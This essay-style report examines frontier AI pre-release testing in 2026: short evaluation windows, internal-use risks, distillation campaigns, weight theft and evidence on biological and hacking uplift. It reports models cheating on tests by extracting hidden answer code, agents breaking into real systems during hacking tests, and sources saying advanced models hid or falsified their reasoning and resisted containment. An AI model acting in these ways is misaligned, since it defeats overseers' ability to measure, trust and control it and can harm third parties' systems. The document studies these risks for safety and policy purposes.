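A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. To rule out the second explanation, testers improve their instructions, give the model software tools, train it further on the subject and let it try many times. If a model succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts on average, testers who let it try ten times have a 60 percent chance of seeing no success. With a hundred attempts, that chance falls below 1 percent.

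Human trials are slower. To measure uplift in laboratory work, researchers have to recruit novices and watch them for weeks, because people often have to repeat steps that went wrong.

Outside testers also need time to design experiments for a model they have just received. Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo gave no formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

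Testers then have to check that the model did not cheat to get its score. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so a quick automatic score would have been misleading.

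### Internal use, limited release and general release

A developer usually uses a new model internally first. It may then release the model to selected customers, and finally to the public. The public can misuse the model only once it is generally released, but other dangers start earlier.

Models have already caused harm during testing. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models could reach those systems because a testing partner had left an internet connection open. One of the models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

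Anthropic responded by pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. During the pause, outsiders could not measure how well new models hacked. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the tests under stricter rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For example, before a test begins, the testers should have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision. This makes testing safer but longer.

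Anthropic and OpenAI now treat internal use as a step with its own risks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers a review done before staff start using a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment.

### The report of April 2025

The best-known evidence of rushed testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but the newspaper reported that testers were getting only days with the new o3 model. People involved said the tests had become less thorough, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were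 discovered only two months into testing, so a test lasting a few days could easily have missed them.

OpenAI had promised to train versions of its models on dangerous subjects to see how much a determined person could get out of them, but according to the report, it had done so only with older, weaker models. It also reportedly tested unfinished versions of its models and then kept developing them, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

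OpenAI replied that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones, that automation had made testing faster, and that no agreed standard required the special training. Automation does speed up some tests, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But it does not make a laboratory trial much shorter or explain why OpenAI tested its older models more thoroughly than its newer ones.

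Some testers had only days, but METR had about three weeks with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It still described this as "only three weeks".

### How long outsiders get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Outside testers have usually had less. The periods up to April 2026 in this table come from miclchen, who compiled them with AI help and spot-checked them, and the last two come from METR's summaries of its own tests:

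| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
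| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Many developers do not publish these times, and different testers need different amounts of time, so the table cannot show a reliable trend. But even the ten business days METR had in September were half what the European code recommends. METR called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary.

METR ran Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in June 2026, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities, but could not find one. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

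Outsiders have since received more information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI had earlier let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, which is a more direct way to find out what a model can do than reviewing information from its developer.

Developers sometimes have a model tested weeks before its release. METR recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR was uncertain then but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Before the release, METR also finished a wider study of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

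The companies keep some control over what outsiders publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of the 5.1 and 5.2 models, though METR approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

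### The zone of ambiguity

In biology, some important questions would remain open even if testers had a full 20 business days. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" when it explained why it was rewriting its safety policy. Its models know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use failed tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either.

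A model that fails a quick biology test probably can't help a novice do dangerous laboratory work, but one that answers hard questions about viruses may still be unable to guide a novice through an experiment that keeps failing. To find out, researchers have to watch novices work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

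Suppose researchers had begun a 20-week trial of Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of its release. The trial in this timeline is invented, but the models and their dates are real:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's models | The trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 goes on general release | Researchers start recruiting and training novices |
| 5 March | | Laboratory work begins |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | The novices are in their fifth week |
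| 28 May | | Laboratory work ends |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release | Researchers are analysing the data |
| 25 June | | The results are ready |

A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* calculated that Mythos Preview appeared 61 days after Opus 4.6. By the time the trial ended, Opus 4.6 would have been on sale for 20 weeks, and Anthropic would have released a much stronger model.

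Results from a slow trial can be evidence that later models are dangerous, but they can rarely show that those models are safe. If Opus 4.6 had helped the novices a great deal, Anthropic could reasonably assume that Fable 5 would help at least as much without its safeguards. But if Opus 4.6 had made no difference, that would be little evidence that Fable 5 was safe.

Researchers could start sooner by using an unfinished version of the model. That would save some weeks, but like OpenAI's testers, they could not be sure whether the finished model was more capable.

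### Research tests that models have outgrown

Tests of whether models can do AI research have a different problem. Once a model can do nearly every task in a test, the score can hardly rise, so a slightly better model and a far better one get nearly the same score. Testers then have to write harder tasks, which takes time, or rely on less direct evidence.

In August 2026, Anthropic said that its most concrete research tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios. It still concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, but with less confidence than in earlier reports.

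The remaining measures can disagree. On one overall index of capability, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. A test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers suggested a large improvement, with Model 2 scoring 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scoring 50.3 percent. But the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 percent, higher than Mythos 5, so it is hard to know how much weight to give one score.

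Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automated research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. It agreed after seeing further evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research. METR's review is dated 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Part of the reassurance therefore came from seeing what happened after release, which is a poor way to test for catastrophic risk.

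METR has similar trouble with its own methods. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

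### Models that companies held back

Developers sometimes delay releasing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Even if they were right, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

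OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had reached the threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to go public, so they had to reassure investors about growth as well as governments about safety.

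Companies can measure a model's hacking ability fairly quickly because the whole task happens on computers. Results come more slowly in biology, where Anthropic has mostly released its models with precautionary safeguards, treating them as if they had crossed a threshold when it could not show that they had. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and with Fable 5 in 2026.

Applying safeguards for a higher level of danger before a trial is finished is a sensible response to missing evidence. It makes the unfinished trial much less worrying, because a bad result would change little. But the precaution covers only the threshold the company has in mind. In September Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were below the next threshold, which concerns helping experts develop novel weapons, and kept the same biology safeguards. If that judgement was wrong, those safeguards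 may be too weak to stop such experts.

Model 2 is weaker evidence of restraint. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. A company gives up little by withholding a model it never meant to sell. Mowshowitz thinks the model might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might think releasing it would be too dangerous or would probably speed up its rivals.

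### Employees who doubt their own models

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the employees' debates told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

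According to the sources, more capable models get better at cheating on the tests they are rewarded for passing during training. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If the sources are right, more time for testing will not be enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over.

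OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. But it also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees agree with them, so the report is better evidence of a serious dispute than of how dangerous the models are. Still, some of the people who know most about the unreleased models fear that executives will put profits before safety. Outsiders cannot check whether they are right because they cannot freely test those models.

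### What a careful release cannot do

A limited release keeps a model away from most customers but does not prevent its theft. In early April 2026, around the time of Mythos Preview's restricted release, Anthropic decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Even so, the company said in August that it could not stop the most capable states, so one of them might have obtained the model Anthropic was withholding from the public.

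Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and postpones its release from 1 June to 1 September to complete a biology trial. The delay prevents three months of misuse by customers. But it also gives thieves six months instead of three to steal the model before release, when theft is more attractive because there is no other way to get it. The delay has some security benefits, since the company can keep fewer copies of the weights and outsiders cannot query the model to distil it. These benefits don't help much if a state is already inside the company's network.

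A delay before training does not have this drawback. Anthropic told Mills that it had postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

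## How dangerous capabilities spread beyond their developers

A developer that withholds a model may still fail to keep its abilities to itself. Other people might steal the weights, distil the model by training their own on its answers, download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, or reach the same level through their own research. These routes give people different things, at different speeds and costs:

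| Route | What the recipient gets | How fast | Main costs | Safeguards | Can the developer notice or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model, perhaps before its release | At once, when the copy is complete | The break-in, and chips to run the model | Only trained refusals, which further training can erode | It may never notice, and cannot get the copy back |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a model the recipient trains | Weeks or months | Access to the model, and training | The developer's filters and monitoring stay behind | It can spot many campaigns and close accounts, but cannot undo the training |
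| Open-weight release | The whole published model | At once, but usually months after closed models reach that level | Chips to run the model | Only trained refusals, which are often easy to get around | The developer chooses the release and cannot reverse it |
| Independent catching up | A similar model, and the skill to build the next one | Months or years | Researchers, data and a full training run | Whatever the new developer adds | It notices if the rival reveals the model, but cannot reverse it |

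Real cases often combine these routes. If a company distils an American model and then publishes the weights of its own model, it gives everyone access to capabilities that few could have extracted themselves.

### The distillation campaigns

Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

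The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think it has saved them a lot of time and money. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on general release in June and Kimi K3 was out by late July, so if the agencies are right, a company can distill a new model within weeks of its general release.

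Some of the agencies' dates can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This may only be a mistake in the dates, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published the same month, reports that operators the company links to Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, they sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In each request, the operators told Claude to write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly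 moved to another group.

Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. It says both companies secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Some of those customers were Chinese companies and police contractors, whose confidential data went to an American company.

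At an illustrative price of ten cents each, 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million. The distiller would also have to pay for its own training, but this is little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Stolen access keys would reduce the cost further.

A developer can detect a distillation campaign from its accounts and traffic, but some ways of obtaining a model's answers are harder to detect. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had saved other people's conversations with Claude. Closing SenseTime's own accounts would not stop this. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes transcripts less useful for training. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would make distillation less rewarding, but customers who were wrongly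 suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

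The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation itself is normal, but its reply did not address the alleged fake accounts and stolen keys. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants stronger action against them, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, its account is detailed, and the American agencies name five of the same companies. The evidence that large campaigns took place is strong, but the evidence on how much they improved the Chinese models is much weaker, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned.

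### What distillation transfers less well than theft

Someone distilling a model can only copy what the developer lets them see. Anthropic has found no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it ever offered to the general public. A thief inside the company's network could take either model, or an unreleased one such as Model 2.

Safeguards against misuse also make distillation harder. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers therefore protected some of Fable's abilities from a rival, but Z.ai may have got much of what it wanted from the other company's model.

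Blocking dangerous questions does not fully prevent distillation from producing a dangerous model. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. General reasoning helps with nearly every task, and a distiller can collect examples of it from answers to ordinary programming questions.

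Test results suggest that hacking skills may transfer less well than general ability. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was about three months behind the best closed models on an index of general ability. But it was far behind them in British and American government tests on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and could not complete the hardest stages of an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be why. Moonshot may instead have done little training on hacking.

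In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that distilled models did not match the full performance of the originals. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. Z.ai's next models support Lebovic's point. A company can distil a model and then improve the copy by having it practise.

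Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from later training. That training more than doubled its scores at exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. The model then beat Fable 5 on one test of that skill, though safeguards may have lowered Fable's score. Distillation alone would probably not have achieved this, so the improvement seems to combine distillation with Z.ai's own work. That makes it hard to tell how much of any Chinese model came from independent research.

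### How long a lead lasts

The most recent general estimate, from 3 December 2026, puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a closed model first matched its score on an index of AI progress. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November, and the estimate adds the 29 days since then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

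The gap between open-weight and closed models is probably longer for hacking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. They warned that some models' scores came from only a few tests. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

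The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests may better reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar work. Hacking ability can also spread faster than general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from the previous December overall, but like one from February at hacking.

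A protected lead therefore seems to last about three months for general ability and four to seven for hacking, counting from the closed model's release. Security before the release lengthens the lead. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, existed at least 47 days before Anthropic released it. If open-weight models match its hacking five months after release, good security would have kept those abilities from thieves for at least six and a half months. Each new model starts a new lead, so the benefit continues for as long as the developer stays ahead.

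Better defences against distillation might lengthen the lead, but the case of Mythos Preview suggests that keeping one model away from distillers is not enough. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, about five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but they also say the model can help defenders.

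Z.ai knew the model was dangerous, so it held back the weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access.

### The chips a thief needs

Running one copy of a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose the copy takes up one terabyte and each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Five chips can hold the weights, and a criminal gang could rent or buy a server with eight, which leaves some memory for the model's computations.

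A few good attacks can also be cheap to build. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches their users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. The model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. The computing cost $1,000, and the attack worked against six recent releases. A stolen model might cost more to run, but a gang could probably afford to use it in the same way.

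A state that wanted to automate AI research would need many more chips, enough to run thousands of copies of the model and their experiments. Improving the model also takes chips, though not necessarily as many as building it did. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, and a state with stolen weights could do the same. A gang might remove the model's refusals but would probably struggle to make it much more capable.

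Chip controls therefore limit what a state can do with a stolen model more than what a gang can do with one. *Situational Awareness* and Harjas both warn that a state could use a stolen model to speed up its own research, and a shortage of chips would slow that research. The shortage would do little to stop someone from running the model on one server to attack a hospital.

### Keeping models from terrorists

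Some people conclude that developers should concentrate on stopping terrorists and criminals, even if states can still get past their defenses. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the fullest case for this in the chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* on non-proliferation, or limiting the spread of dangerous technology. They think publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because anyone could use a published model and terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons.

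They also think the measures needed to stop a superpower would do too much damage. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Removing them would send their talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site. The paper predicts that rival states will deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage such attempts. Sealing off a project could make a rival more likely to attack it.

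Their plan has three parts. The first is to track advanced AI chips much as governments track enriched uranium, with licences for every sale and transfer, inspections, and chips that can report their location or lock themselves. The second is to protect weights and research from terrorists and from employees who might publish them for ideological reasons. For example, companies could claim to have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they had, so that thieves would be afraid to rely on a stolen copy. The third is to stop terrorists from misusing models available to customers, through filters, identity checks and mandatory government tests.

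Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. They point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on weapons control because all three feared losing control of their weapons. They present non-proliferation as a way to give society time to prepare, not as a permanent solution.

The chip controls are the part of this plan that is weakest against terrorists. The argument for them is based on a reported correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores. But a thief, or someone who downloads an open-weight model, benefits from computing power the developer has already used. Tracking large shipments of chips could stop a terrorist group from training a frontier model, which few such groups could do anyway, but it would be much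 harder to stop one from using a single server.

### What a state might do with stolen weights

Stopping criminals from stealing model weights matters less if states pass on the weights that they steal themselves. No state is publicly known to have stolen a closed frontier model, so what a state would do with one is a matter of judgement.

A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. It could use the model to spy or to improve its own AI, while publishing it would help the state's enemies and might reveal the theft. Keeping the model private would prevent terrorists from using it against the public, but the state could still do so.

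The state might also lose the model to another thief. It would probably give copies to several agencies and companies, and each copy would be another target. The original developer could not help protect them and might not even know they existed.

Finally, someone might publish the model. A state could do this to destroy an American company's commercial advantage. It could also give the weights to a domestic company, which might retrain the model and release it under its own name. Outsiders might then mistake the theft for distillation.

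Security that stops criminals but not states still helps, but it helps less when models stolen by states often reach criminals. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a state steals a model, and a separate 30 percent chance that criminals steal it directly. If one state theft in ten leads to criminals getting the model, the total chance that they get it is about 34 percent. Better security that cuts the chance of direct theft by criminals to 5 percent, but doesn't affect the state's chance, lowers the total to about 10 percent. If eight state thefts in ten lead to criminals getting it, the same improvement lowers the total from 58 to 43 percent.

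A leak from a state that has stolen a model also has to happen quickly to make much difference. If open-weight models match the stolen model's hacking ability within five months, a state that keeps it secret for that long prevents most of the extra harm criminals could do with it. The state would have to keep a model with rare biological abilities secret for longer if other developers agreed not to publish anything similar.

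There is some evidence that states' methods spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026, it had seen every kind of attacker it investigated, including individuals, work this way. But these attackers did not need a state's secrets, because anyone can download software that does much of this. A state can protect model weights more easily than it can hide its methods, which its victims can observe.

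Stopping criminals therefore seems worthwhile even if states can still steal weights, as long as states usually keep the stolen weights to themselves for at least a few months. Developers would still have to improve their security to stop criminals, since OpenAI and Anthropic may not have reached even SL3.

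## How much biological and cyber risk remains

The harm an unguarded model causes depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. Researchers have tested this for biology in controlled trials, but the participants weren't trying to hurt anyone. The evidence on hacking comes from attacks on real victims, with no comparison group to show how the same attackers would have done without AI.

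### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks in molecular biology. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

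*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks: growing cells, copying and joining DNA, and producing a virus. Of the 76 people with only the internet, 5 completed all three (6.6 percent). The researchers had chosen completion of all three tasks as their main measure in advance.

With only nine successes, the trial's estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The novices' chance of success without AI was 6.6 percent, and AI might have cut that to a quarter or raised it to about 17 percent. The trial makes a tenfold effect from mid-2025 models very unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling.

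The AI group did better on 16 of 17 other measures, though Active Site calls this only a trend. Among people who completed the study, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without it. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of several comparisons, and the analysis excludes everyone who quit.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters associated a future trial of this kind showing a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected less than a fivefold increase because novices with AI account for only part of that risk.

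### Written tests and older models

AI helps novices much more with written and computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on these tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a test of practical virology questions, people with AI averaged 28 percent and people without it averaged 5 percent.

On one task in that study, though, a long virology exercise, people with AI scored 53 percent and people without it 58 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the part AI would have helped with. If so, written tests partly measure how well a model searches the literature, which a determined attacker can do without AI, only more slowly.

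Written tests also don't cover laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), yet models of about that generation gave Active Site's novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses the gap between such test scores and an estimate of real danger.

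Companies still rely on written exercises because they are quick. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan how to rebuild a historical pandemic virus, with help from either the company's new Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. It concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The trial also compared the two models with each other, so it is poor evidence of what either adds to an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

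Laboratory trials have the opposite weakness, because their results come from older models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of Active Site's participants and found that the models had often given them incorrect advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right.

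Some novices in the trial may have failed because they followed bad instructions, which a novice can hardly recognise as bad. If they had failed only because they lacked manual skill, better models might not have helped them much. But newer models give fewer bad instructions, so the same trial could show more uplift today. Measuring how much more would require a new trial.

Biologists also disagree about how hard the hands-on work is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not count on inexperience to protect it. Active Site's figures partly support this, because most participants who stayed to the end learned to grow cells, even without AI. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, so people may be able to learn each skill in a few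 weeks and still almost always fail to combine them.

Researchers could reduce the delay by testing models before release, but finding participants takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) studied a pre-release model in four weapons fields. The study invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams, which play the part of attackers.

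### Trained biologists and known misuse

None of these trials tested experienced laboratory workers. A model that does not help novices could still be dangerous if a professional used it.

Anthropic treats the two groups separately. In its February 2026 report, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams, including those with experts, produce novel weapons. It rated this risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty", a worse rating than it gave at the time to the risk of individuals making known weapons. Yet the only current protection it listed specifically against novel weapons was continuing to monitor what its models could do. Its classifiers against known weapons probably help here too, but an expert with a respectable research question is harder to tell from a legitimate scientist.

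Some people have tried to misuse models for biology. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of misuse. A disrupted attempt is much stronger evidence that someone wanted help than that they could have built a weapon with Claude's help.

### A network with no planted way in

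A model can carry out a hacking attack from beginning to end, although it cannot grow a virus. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over its small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 1 December the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and intruder-detection software on each machine. Nobody had deliberately left a way in, according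 to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no valid login. Its goal was to get the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, and with it control of their Windows machines. The institute gave the models this goal and no further help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

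| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
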